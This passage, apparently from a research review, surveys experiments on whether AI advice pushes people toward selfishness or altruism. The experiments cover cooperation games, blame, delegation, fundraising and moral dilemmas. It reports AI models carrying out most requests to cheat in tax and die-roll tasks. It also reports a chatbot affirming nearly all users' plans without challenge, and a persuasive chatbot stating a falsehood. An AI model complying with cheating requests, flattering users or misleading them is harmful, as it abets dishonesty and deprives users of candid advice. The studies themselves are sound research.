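Among people who did not know about the bias, the chatbot that promoted defection reduced cooperation, but the one that promoted cooperation had no detectable effect on choices. Both chatbots changed these people's beliefs about what the other player would do. Among people who knew about the bias, cooperation rose with the chatbot that promoted it and fell with the one that promoted defection, although Aharon and colleagues had predicted that neither would have an effect.

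Aharon and colleagues chose payoffs that had produced a cooperation rate of 50.6% in an earlier experiment, so they could expect about half of players to cooperate without advice. This probably left a chatbot about as much room to raise cooperation as to lower it. But the chatbot experiment was too small to settle whether one direction worked better. With about 100 people in each group, a chatbot had to change the cooperation rate by roughly 14 percentage points for the effect to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and the sizes of the two effects had to differ by about 24 points for that difference to be clearly distinguishable.

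The selfish chatbot also had the better argument in this game. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (7 points instead of 5 if the other cooperates, 2 instead of 1 if the other defects), and the chatbot told one participant roughly that. The cooperative chatbot told another that cooperating would maximise their earnings, which is false. In the flood game, by contrast, the selfish chatbot misled players about their own interests. An experimenter could give each chatbot only true statements, but it would still be hard to design a fair contest if the facts supported one side more than the other.

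The results among people who knew about the bias suggest that advice can work by changing what players expect of each other. If both players know that a chatbot is urging both of them to cooperate, each has some reason to expect the other to do so. For people who cooperate only when they think others will, that expectation may matter more than the chatbot's argument. The lack of that expectation could also explain why the cooperative chatbot had no detectable effect on choices when players did not know what the other person's chatbot would recommend.

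### AI advisers that did not help groups cooperate

Most research on AI advisers in these games has looked for ways to increase cooperation, and many of the attempts have failed. *Norms in Conflict: Why AI Advisors Fail to Improve Human Coordination* (Qiao, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2026) reports one such failure. Shen, Karpus, Kosch, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) gave some players AI assistance in a prisoner's dilemma and in a trust game, where one player decides how much money to entrust to another. Overall cooperation did not change significantly.

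Møller and colleagues argue that earlier advisers had little effect because they tried to improve players' information or strategic reasoning, whereas the flood-game chatbots tried to persuade. Their fixed message recommended high contributions but could not respond to objections, and it had almost no effect, which fits this idea. But the earlier studies also used different games, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of persuasion.

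Some advisers seem to have reduced cooperation. Brito, Duarte and colleagues (2025) report this in *Assistant Robots with an Agenda foster Uncooperative Behaviors*. Renoux, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Agent-Based Feedback on Prosociality in Social Dilemmas*, found a small reduction even when the adviser only described the consequences of players' choices.

The 265 participants each managed a farm threatened by a spreading pest. In every round, they received five coins and decided how many to pay into a shared fund for controlling the pest. They believed that four other people were playing, but a program made those players' decisions and contributed an average of about three coins for each of them. In alternate rounds, a cartoon robot called Pat the Bot gave some participants information about the game.

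When Pat pointed out basic features of the dilemma, such as the shared fund and the spread of the pest, participants' contributions rose immediately afterwards, but the increase did not last through the game. When Pat described the financial consequences of individual and joint contributions, participants became slightly more selfish.

The rules of the game suggest why. If *c* is the total number of coins in the fund, the chance of stopping the pest in that round is

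0.2*c* / (1 + 0.2*c*)

When all five players give three coins, the fund holds 15 and the chance of staying safe is 75%. If one player gives nothing, that player saves three coins and everyone's chance falls only to about 71%. By explaining the consequences, Pat may therefore have helped participants notice how little they lost by giving less, without recommending that they do so. This fits Burton-Chellew and Guérin's explanation that contributions fall because players learn.

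The effect of Pat's reminders faded quickly in the flood game. Falling contributions from other players cannot explain this, because the other farmers were computer-controlled and contributed a mostly fair amount throughout. Prosocial reminders may lose their effect even in a group that continues to cooperate. But Renoux and colleagues did not test a selfish push, which might have faded just as quickly.

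Some other findings are more encouraging. Renoux and colleagues cite a survey of 23 studies, 52% of which found that interacting with an AI system, usually a robot, made people more prosocial. Babin and Chauhan also found that AI advice increased prosocial behaviour, but their participants made one-shot decisions, so the study could not show whether the effect would fade.

Cooperative advice may also lose its effect because each member of a group can gain by not cooperating. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025), participants acting as competing firms received advice from an algorithm. When it recommended keeping prices high, which would benefit all the firms at their customers' expense, prices rose at first but later drifted back towards the competitive level. The firms' cooperation was not altruistic, but it may have faded because each firm could gain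 by undercutting the others. Members of a group trying to prevent a flood face the same temptation to gain at the others' expense.

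## Blame and punishment after following AI advice

An employee who keeps the $300 may later have to explain that choice to a colleague. Saying "The chatbot said it was fine" could soften the colleague's reaction, as Bénabou and colleagues' theory of excuses predicts. Advice to return the money offers no such protection, because an employee who returns it has little to excuse. If others accept AI advice as an excuse, people have a reason to follow selfish advice even when its arguments haven't convinced them.

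### Paying to punish selfish choices

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had 60 people choose between two options. The selfish option gave the chooser 100 points, worth £4, and gave nothing to a carbon-offsetting charity. The prosocial option gave the chooser 60 points and the charity 40. Before choosing, some people read a text by another participant or by GPT-4 that recommended one of the options, while the rest read nothing.

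Another 633 people then acted as evaluators. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishing a chooser, who lost three points for every point spent. Each evaluator made ten decisions, one for every combination of choice and advice. They knew what the advice recommended and whether a person or an AI had written it, but they did not read the advice itself.

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. The average fell to 4.34 when the chooser had received selfish advice and rose to 6.12 when the chooser had received prosocial advice. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference. The researchers had predicted both, because people tend to blame others less for acts that seem to result from outside pressure. Someone who chooses selfishly after prosocial advice has resisted pressure in the other direction, so the choice looks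 more deliberate.

Selfish advice therefore worked as an excuse, but it reduced punishment by only about a fifth. The table shows the average consequences for choosers, in points. The fourth row accounts for the fact that evaluators also spent about two points on punishing prosocial choices.

| | No advice | Selfish advice | Prosocial advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for choosing selfishly | 16 | 13 | 18 |
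| Left after a selfish choice | 84 | 87 | 82 |
| Left after a prosocial choice | 54 | 53 | 55 |
| Gain from choosing selfishly | 30 | 34 | 27 |

(One published average, for prosocial choices after human prosocial advice, seems to be a misprint, so the table uses the value that the paper's regression implies.)

Selfish choosers came out ahead in every case. Without punishment they would have earned 40 extra points, and after punishment they still earned 27 extra, even when they had gone against prosocial advice. Evaluators would have had to spend about 15 of their 20 points on punishment to make selfishness unprofitable. The excuse of having followed advice saved a selfish chooser about three points, or 13p.

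Selfish advice lowered punishment by 1.07 points and prosocial advice raised it by 0.71. The difference in size is 0.36 points, with a standard error of about 0.26, so chance could explain why selfish advice appeared to have a larger effect on how people judged others.

Evaluators may partly have been rewarding people for following advice. Choosers who followed their advice received less punishment than those who went against it, by 1.78 points for selfish choices and 0.50 for prosocial ones. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra conclude that credit for compliance does not fully explain why following selfish advice reduced punishment. However, evaluators punished prosocial choices much less to begin with, and the proportional reductions were closer, at 29% for selfish choices and 22% for prosocial ones. Evaluators may therefore have reduced the punishment by a similar share in both cases.

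### When people can choose which advice to mention

The evaluators always learned what advice a chooser had received. Under those conditions, prosocial advice discourages selfishness by reducing the gain from it, just as selfish advice encourages it by increasing that gain. But conversations with chatbots are usually private. An employee who keeps the $300 can mention that a chatbot approved, or stay silent if it objected. If colleagues infer nothing from the silence, selfish advice would raise the gain from selfishness from 30 points to 34, while prosocial advice would leave it at 30. The experiment did not test this possibility.

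An employee could also keep asking a chatbot until it approved, which might make the excuse of following its advice less credible. But evidence from human advisers suggests that such an excuse can work even when people have some reason to doubt the advice. *Moral Perceptions of Advised Actions* found that advice to be selfish substantially reduced punishment, even though everyone knew that the advisers had an incentive to tell decision-makers what they wanted to hear. The advice seems to have made selfishness look both more necessary and more morally acceptable. The paper also found signs that selfish decision-makers acted more selfishly when advisers were available.

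The 60 choosers' decisions cannot show whether selfish or prosocial advice changed behaviour more. The researchers recruited the choosers only so that evaluators would have real people to punish. If the researchers divided them evenly among the conditions, about 24 people read each kind of advice and 12 read none. With groups that small, even a 30-percentage-point difference in selfish choices between people with and without advice could be due to chance. The choosers also knew that evaluators would see the advice they had received and could take away their points, so their decisions would have reflected both how persuasive the advice was and how useful it was as an excuse.

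### Does it matter that the adviser was an AI?

Evaluators spent an average of 4.33 points punishing people who chose selfishly after an AI advised it, and 4.35 points when a person gave the advice. The 95% range for the difference extends only about a third of a point either way, so this is firmer evidence than most null results, and AI advice was probably at least 70% as good an excuse as human advice. After prosocial advice, average punishment was 6.03 points with AI advisers and 6.21 with human advisers, a gap that chance could also explain.

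The researchers had expected human advice to excuse selfish choices more than AI advice would, because people tend to see machines as having no intentions. The evaluators' responsibility ratings did lean that way. On a scale from 0 (the chooser was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was), ratings averaged 37.8 when a selfish chooser had followed human advice and 35.7 when the chooser had followed AI advice. Perhaps this difference was too small for evaluators to pay to punish one group more than the other. The responsibility question also asked them to divide responsibility between chooser and adviser, whereas they could punish only the chooser.

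Across all the cases with advice, evaluators gave the adviser an average of 26.9 out of 100. Like the participants in the dice experiment, they placed most of the responsibility on the person who acted.

### Advice without reasons

The evaluators excused people after learning what the advice recommended, without reading the advice itself. A recommendation alone may also be enough to sway the people who receive it. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five, either with a supporting argument or without one. The researchers told half the participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and the other half that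 it came from "a moral advisor".

The table shows the percentage who said that pushing the stranger was right.

| | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

The direction of ChatGPT's advice made a difference of 43 percentage points when the advice included reasons and 54 when it didn't. Participants found the advice more plausible with reasons, but the reasons did not detectably change its influence, and the data suggest that a large increase is unlikely.

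Those who followed the advice also rated it as more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than a moral adviser (4.31 versus 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, for the versions with reasons), even though the text was the same and they considered ChatGPT the lesser moral authority. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people first took the advice to escape a painful choice and then justified having done so. Since ChatGPT had little authority to appeal to, they told themselves that its advice made sense.

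Removing the story did not weaken the advice, which fits poorly with the version of the excuse theory in which a story works by changing what people believe about harm. Bénabou and colleagues also hold that commands without reasons work only from a trusted source, yet ChatGPT's recommendations worked without reasons despite its low moral authority. These results fit better with the idea that people want permission and will accept it from almost anyone.

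Nobody in the trolley experiment stood to gain from either answer. Many people do not know what to do about the stranger on the bridge, whereas the employee with the extra $300 probably knows what honesty requires and would prefer an excuse to ignore it. Being told "keep it" without a reason might not provide that excuse. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether advice in one direction was more persuasive. The researchers counted only participants who could later identify both the adviser and the recommendation, which probably excluded some people who had paid the advice little attention.

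A die-roll experiment could test the permission account directly by advising people either to report a six or to report the truth, with or without reasons. If people needed reasons to follow only the selfish advice, they would be looking for excuses. If they followed both kinds of advice without reasons, they would not need an excuse to lie.

### Handing the decision to a machine

People can also tell an AI to act for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025), 597 participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a machine to report them, using one of three methods. The table shows roughly how many were honest.

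| How participants reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 3, report 6" | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second experiment gave similar figures, although participants could choose whether to delegate and only about half did. Honesty fell most when participants could get the machine to cheat without telling it how. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can say that they never asked for a lie, which they could not say after writing "if 3, report 6".

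However, the 15% figure exaggerates the contrast. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the most accurate one as honest, so a participant choosing at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. Likewise, only one of the three sets of example data was fully honest. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of the share of honest participants, so these categories do not explain the whole effect.

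Nobody in this experiment urged participants to cheat or to be honest, so unlike the persuasion experiments, it can't compare selfish and prosocial pushes. It shows what people do when they can put some distance between themselves and a lie. A chatbot's advice might provide similar distance, particularly if the user asks a vague question such as "how do I get the most out of this?" and lets the chatbot supply the dishonest part.

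The researchers had not expected honesty to drop from 95% to 75% when participants had to spell out the lie in a rule. Even the distance created by a plainly worded rule seems to have made people more willing to lie. But participants' answers to questions about guilt and responsibility showed no clear pattern, so the idea that they felt less responsible is an inference from their behavior.

The vagueness of the instruction may matter more than whether it goes to a machine or a person. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for detectably more from machines than from people. In a similar experiment about reporting taxable income, participants wanted machines to declare 83% of the income and people to declare 85%, a small but statistically clear difference. But the AI models carried out about 60% of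 requests to cheat as much as possible in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task, while people carried out roughly 25% to 40%. Delegating to a machine can therefore produce more dishonesty even if it does not make people more willing to cheat.

### Do people feel or look less responsible?

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) comes closer to isolating responsibility. In its dictator game, participants divided $10 with a recipient and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. ChatGPT didn't choose the amount, and involving it made the experiment take longer. Around 35% of participants involved it anyway, and they gave significantly less than the others. Since they chose to involve it, they may already have been planning to give less. But prosocial people, who would normally give more, were especially likely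 to involve ChatGPT. This fits the idea that people with a stronger conscience have more use for an excuse.

People also hand over moral decisions when they have nothing to gain. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked 5,639 people to choose between a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A for seven. The choice did not affect their pay. In the larger of two experiments, 28% delegated the decision when they could give it to an AI, compared with 18% when they could give it to another person. Those who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they delegated to an AI.

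Some people may have delegated because they trusted the AI's judgement. In the smaller experiment, 44% of those who delegated to an AI said it would make a better decision, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. But in the larger experiment, people who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 versus 2.63 out of 5). The researchers assigned the real and hypothetical versions at random, so the difference suggests that people thought better of the AI when they had more reason to want its help.

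Not every study finds that people feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine than with another person. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had participants make a dictator-game decision jointly with one or the other, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty participants felt.

It is also uncertain whether delegating to a machine protects someone from blame. In Feier, Gogoll and Uhl's *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), 149 participants could let either their own puzzle answers or those of an agent, human or algorithm, determine another person's pay. That person could then raise or lower the participant's earnings. After a wrong answer, participants who had relied on an algorithm received 4.4 units more than those who had relied on themselves, a statistically significant difference. Those who had relied on a human agent received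 1.0 unit more, which was not significant. But the 3.5-unit difference between those two effects has a standard error of about 2.7, so the experiment does not establish that algorithms protect people from blame better than human agents do. It also covered only mistakes, and people may be less forgiving of someone who used a machine to enrich themselves.

Delegation does not always make people more selfish, either. First results in RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* show that delegating to an AI increased prosocial choices in a dictator game but reduced cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma and two other games. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more prosocial behaviour in a game similar to Møller and colleagues' flood game. If people mainly treated delegation as permission to be selfish, they should not have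 become more generous in the dictator game or the collective risk dilemma.

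## Experiments in which AI argues for giving or for a moral view

Experiments on charitable giving show that AI can push people towards altruism, although honesty advice had no detectable effect in the die-roll experiments and the cooperative chatbot's effect in the flood game was short-lived. In one giving experiment, a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot led people to give away about a fifth more of a cash bonus. But none of the giving experiments included a chatbot that argued for keeping the money, so they cannot show whether AI pushes people more easily towards altruism or self-interest.

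### Whether giving cost anything

*Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion* reports an experiment in which 1,949 American participants divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which does an unusual amount of good per dollar. An AI conversation in favour of the malaria charity raised donations to it by 45.9% compared with a control conversation, and a single AI-written message raised them by 28.7%. The experiment did not test altruism, because participants could not keep any of the money. The AI changed their minds about where money does the most good, and following its advice took no money from them, though some may have been reluctant to give less to their favourite charity.

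In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants read six short social-media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. GPT-4.5 had written three of the posts and people had written the other three. Each participant had a bonus of ten cents to divide between themselves and the charities however they liked.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
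|---|---|---|
| Participants | 658 | 642 |
| Human writers | 16 students of behavioural science | 164 members of the public, competing for $10 prizes |
| Share of bonus given per AI post | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Share of bonus given per human post | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| AI posts' share of all donations, among donors | 52.7% | 55.3% |

The AI's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance in either experiment, but it was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, or less than a third of a cent per post. Readers also rated the AI posts as more persuasive (5.09 versus 4.84 out of 7 in the first experiment, and 4.81 versus 4.46 in the second).

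Caffier and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 wrote slightly better appeals than the human writers in their experiments. The results are weaker evidence about altruism, even though participants could keep the money. Everyone saw AI and human posts side by side, so an extra fraction of a cent for an AI post may have come from a human post rather than from money the participant would have kept. Participants gave away about 81% of the bonus in the first experiment and 71% in the second, but people may give away a dime easily, and there was no group that read no appeals to show how much they would have given unprompted.

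Their experiments also tested personalisation, which in the flood game seemed to help only the selfish chatbot over the whole game. Some posts addressed the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, personalisation made no detectable difference. In the second, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic ones. Personalisation can therefore help a prosocial push too, though not reliably.

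### AI against professional fundraisers

The best evidence that an AI can make people more generous comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited people online, paid them a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a typed conversation. Some participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

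Unlike the flood game, this experiment had a control group that chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic, so its results show the effect of the appeal itself.

In the paper's November version, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. In the June version, the effects were 17.2 pence for the AI (95% range 11.3 to 23.1) and 6.4 pence for the canvassers. By the June estimates, the share of people who gave something was six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more.

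Giving cost these participants only a little money. They earned about £12 an hour, so the bonus equaled five minutes' pay and the AI's effect about one minute's. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that larger or recurring donations might be harder to influence.

The canvassers had good reason to try, since they earned £140 an hour and could win prizes, but the contest required them to type, and people may be more persuasive face to face. The comparison with the control group matters more for whether a prosocial push from an AI can work at all, and it clearly shows that it can.

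Why it worked is less clear. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants rated it above the canvassers on this, but the gap was even larger on helping them plan how to act and on leading them through a series of small commitments. Facts about the children a donation helps have no obvious counterpart in an argument for keeping the money, but a chatbot making that argument could use the other two techniques, for instance by asking what the participant would like to spend the pound on.

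In September 2026, a median of four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect any effect on donations. One ten-minute conversation might not be expected to influence a new decision months later, and the effect of an argument for keeping the money might have faded just as completely.

An overlapping team had already tested larger sums in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). They gave each of 8,000 UK adults a bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4. Chatbots tried to persuade most of them to sign a petition about a subject such as child poverty or nuclear weapons, while a control group discussed a neutral topic. Participants could then donate some of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

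The persuasive chatbots raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus, or about 8p. Among people with a £2 or £4 bonus, the increase was 12p, roughly 4% of the average bonus in those groups, so the effect did not disappear when people had more to lose, at least within this range. The effect was much smaller than in the Save the Children experiment, perhaps because these chatbots argued for a signature rather than a donation.

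In the same petition experiments, the chatbots changed behaviour mainly among people who already supported the cause. This fits Bénabou and colleagues' theory, in which an argument changes the decisions of people already close to helping. It also suggests that a fundraising chatbot may have little effect on people who don't care about the charity. A chatbot arguing for keeping the money might have the most influence on the same sympathetic people, since they are the ones who might otherwise donate.

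In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people chose how to divide a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. A chatbot with no instructions to favour either side did not change their choices.

### Arguing for duties or for outcomes

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o, each of which argued for a whole approach to ethics. One argued from *deontology*, the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to good results, and the other from *utilitarianism*, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

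Participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged after each discussion whether the act described was appropriate. Every dilemma involved harming someone to achieve a goal. In ten, the benefit outweighed the harm, so a utilitarian would accept the act and a deontologist would reject it. In the other ten, the benefit was too small to outweigh the harm, so both would reject the act.

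Lyu and colleagues used these answers to give each person two scores, with a method called *process dissociation*:

- outcome score = share of low-benefit harms rejected − share of high-benefit harms rejected
- duty score = share of high-benefit harms rejected ÷ (1 − outcome score)

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten low-benefit harms and five of the ten high-benefit ones. Their outcome score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and their duty score is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. If the utilitarian chatbot persuades them to accept two more of the high-benefit harms, their outcome score rises to 0.6 and their duty score falls to 0.75.

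In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The table shows the average of the score each chatbot was trying to raise. Lyu and colleagues standardised the scores, so a score of zero is about average for the experiment.

| | Before | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
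| Duty score, deontological chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Outcome score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The two shifts were almost identical, at 0.83 and 0.84. Two weeks later, 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian one remained.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the deontological effect partly decayed while the utilitarian effect stayed stable, because only the deontological decline was statistically significant. This is the error Gelman warned about. The declines were 0.23 and 0.16 respectively, and the difference of 0.07 has a standard error of about 0.14, judging from the published test results. The experiment gives no good reason to think one effect lasted longer than the other.

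It is uncertain whether either effect lasted, because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. They could have repeated an earlier answer because they remembered it or wanted to be consistent, not because their moral outlook had changed. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit the influence of memory, but new dilemmas would have been a better test of whether the effects lasted.

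A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, the deontological chatbot raised duty scores by 0.77 standard deviations and the utilitarian chatbot raised outcome scores by 0.67. The increases were nearly equal on the paper's own scale, at 0.63 and 0.61. The standardised effects differ more mainly because people's outcome scores varied more after they talked to the utilitarian chatbot.

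The chatbots differed more clearly in how they affected the score they were not trying to raise. The deontological chatbot lowered outcome scores by 0.60, whereas the utilitarian chatbot lowered duty scores by only 0.10, which chance could explain. In the first experiment, neither chatbot detectably changed the score it was not trying to raise, so the difference needs repeating. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) offers some support. Its 6,896 participants, from 12 countries, tended to adjust their judgements towards AI advice, especially when the advice was deontological.

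### Why neither ethical theory is a selfish push

The dilemma experiments do not compare selfishness with altruism. A utilitarian gives their own well-being no more weight than anyone else's, and a deontologist refuses to break certain rules even for personal gain. Participants also had no money at stake when they judged the dilemmas.

Someone who did not care about harming others would accept most harms of both kinds. If they rejected four of the ten low-benefit harms and three of the ten high-benefit ones, their outcome score would be 0.1 and their duty score about 0.33, both far below those of the person in the earlier example. A chatbot that made people more callous should therefore lower both scores, and neither chatbot did.

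A stronger sense of duty does not always lead people to help others more. After the dilemmas in the second experiment, participants considered 11 proposed policies. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the deontological chatbot, by raising duty scores, made people less willing to vote for each one. The policies included the death penalty and torturing terrorists, but also mandatory vaccination and compulsory organ donation, which could save lives. The researchers suggest that people with a stronger sense of duty preferred to avoid responsibility for a possible wrong. They found no comparable effect of the utilitarian chatbot through outcome scores.

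In everyday cases, utilitarian reasoning may be easier to misuse. An employee with an extra $300 could justify keeping it by arguing that the company will barely notice the loss. A consistent utilitarian would also ask whether someone else needs the money more, but a person looking for an excuse can skip that question. A chatbot that argues from outcomes might therefore encourage selfishness by accident, although Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

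Changing people's moral views may not change their behaviour, either. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of chatbot and instructions and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much each one raised support for a petition and how much it raised signing. The shifts Lyu and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence about what people would do with their own money.

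In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) came much closer to the question of self-interest by giving participants AI advice on everyday choices between acting for oneself and acting for others. Participants trusted human advisers more, but found the AI just as persuasive. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, as Krügel and colleagues also found with the trolley problem, though absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues designed their experiments to find out why people follow an AI's advice, not to compare the influence of selfish and altruistic advice. They also measured moral judgements rather than choices that required participants to give something up.

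### The missing comparison

Adding just one more group to the Save the Children experiment, who would talk to a chatbot that argues for keeping the pound, would make it possible to test whether AI sways people more easily toward keeping money or giving it. Without that group, the closest comparison for the 21-pence effect is the selfish chatbot's effect in the flood game, which is measured in tokens and comes from a very different choice.

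*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* provides a template for testing whether AI pushes people more easily toward selfishness than toward altruism. It included selfish advice, prosocial advice and a control group, but its 60 choosers were too few to settle the question. In a follow-up survey, 200 people rated the two options on a scale from 0 (selfish) to 100 (prosocial). The option that gave the charity nothing averaged 20.5 and the other averaged 76.7, so people saw the choice as the researchers intended.

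Researchers running a larger version could first find a charity and a bonus for which people give about half the money without persuasion, leaving equal room to move in either direction. They would then randomly assign participants to a chatbot that asks them to give 20p more than they had planned, one that asks them to give 20p less, or one that discusses something neutral. Both persuasive chatbots would use the same model, write messages of similar length and make only true statements. The one asking for more could explain what a small donation buys, and the one asking for less could point out that the participant earned the money and has no obligation to give it away. Independent raters would check beforehand that the two cases are about equally convincing.

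The experiment would have to be large, but it would be feasible. If donations have a standard deviation of 40p, which is a guess, an experiment with 500 people assigned to each persuasive chatbot and 1,000 to the control group would have an 80% chance of detecting an asymmetry of 10p. Detecting one of 5p would take about 8,000 people in all, as many as took part in the first petition experiment.

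To measure how long each effect lasts, the researchers would give everyone a new bonus some weeks later, with no chatbot, and compare how much of each effect remained. Several months may be too long to wait, since the effect of the AI fundraiser was undetectable by then. Following up with two or three separate groups of participants, each at a different time, would show how quickly each effect faded without one donation decision influencing the next.

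## Which way ordinary chatbots lean when nobody tells them to push

Unlike the chatbots in the flood game and the fundraising experiments, an ordinary assistant has no instructions to persuade. If an employee asks it whether to return the extra $300, it may still favour one answer, or it may back whatever the employee already wants to do.

### Generous when asked on their own

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The researchers asked the models both to give advice and to answer as if they were participants. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good, the models were more altruistic than the people.

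A model has no money to lose, so this altruism is only a pattern in its answers. Still, someone who asked one of these models such a question without revealing a preference would tend to get a more altruistic answer than people gave on average.

Two other habits could have the opposite effect. In dilemmas that set moral rules against costs and benefits, Cheung and colleagues found that the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more than people did. A follow-up with 490 participants found that the models, except GPT-4o, also tended to answer "no", so their verdict depended on how the question was phrased. For the overpaid employee, doing nothing means keeping the money. Both habits would therefore favour answering "no" to "Should I report it?", but the tendency to say "no" would favour returning the money if the employee asked "Is it all right to keep it?" It is uncertain whether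 these habits carry over to cases where self-interest is at stake.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues asked a much newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, how to divide £97 between a participant and the Against Malaria Foundation. It gave the charity everything in 20 out of 20 trials, whether they asked it to answer as a participant or as an adviser.

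### Less generous once the user has a plan

The same model behaved differently in the experiment, where it talked to people who had their own ideas about the money. About 420 of the 572 participants had a chance of winning the £97 in a lottery and decided in advance how much of it they would donate. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, which had no instructions to favour either side. Others discussed it with another participant or with nobody.

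Donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice. Chance could explain all of these differences, but the experiment is weak evidence that the chatbot had no effect. Maier and colleagues calculated that the data were only 2.4 times as likely if the chatbot made no difference as if it made one. Judging from the published test, the 95% range for AI advice compared with no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so the chatbot could have cut donations by as much as a third and probably didn't raise them by much.

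The comparison with the control group is also flawed, because people who received advice typed in a provisional amount before the conversation, while the control group went straight to a final decision. Stating a plan first may have changed what people gave, regardless of the advice. The comparison between AI and human advice avoids this problem, and the evidence for no difference is somewhat stronger in that comparison, at 5.2 to one.

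In the transcripts, the chatbot named an amount in 64% of conversations, and those suggestions averaged £36.70. Human advisers named an amount half as often and averaged £35.90. They came from the same participant pool as the people they advised, so it is unsurprising that the two groups had similar ideas about a reasonable donation. Maier and colleagues conclude that the chatbot reached nearly the same figure by accommodating the user. Its role as an adviser can't explain the drop from £97 to £36.70, because it also gave everything away in that role when it had no user to accommodate.

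The researchers coded 87% of the AI advisers as explicitly or implicitly affirming what the user intended to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. None of the AI advisers challenged the user outright, and only 3% of the human advisers did.

Even so, the average suggestion of £36.70 is more than any of the three groups gave on average, so the suggestions don't look like a selfish push. But the chatbot may have made them mostly to people who already planned to give a lot. If so, we can't infer much from the average about what it would suggest to someone who planned to give £5.

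Babin and Chauhan's experiment also used advice that nobody had steered. Human advisers were asked to write "thoughtful advice to a future player about how best to play". Both human and AI advice made players more prosocial, but human advice had the larger effect. They report that with human advice, players were 14% more likely to choose the cooperative option in the stag hunt, and contributions rose by 19% in the public goods game and 8% in the dictator game.

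The effect was smallest in the dictator game, the only one of the three where giving can't benefit the giver. In the stag hunt, a player who cooperated earned 100 tokens if the other player cooperated too, compared with a guaranteed 50 for not cooperating, so advice to cooperate could appeal to self-interest alone. In the public goods game, each token a player contributed returned three-quarters of a token to that player. The gap between human and AI advice is also hard to interpret, because in at least one version of the experiment players chose which kind to receive. People who chose human advice may have been more cooperative to begin with.

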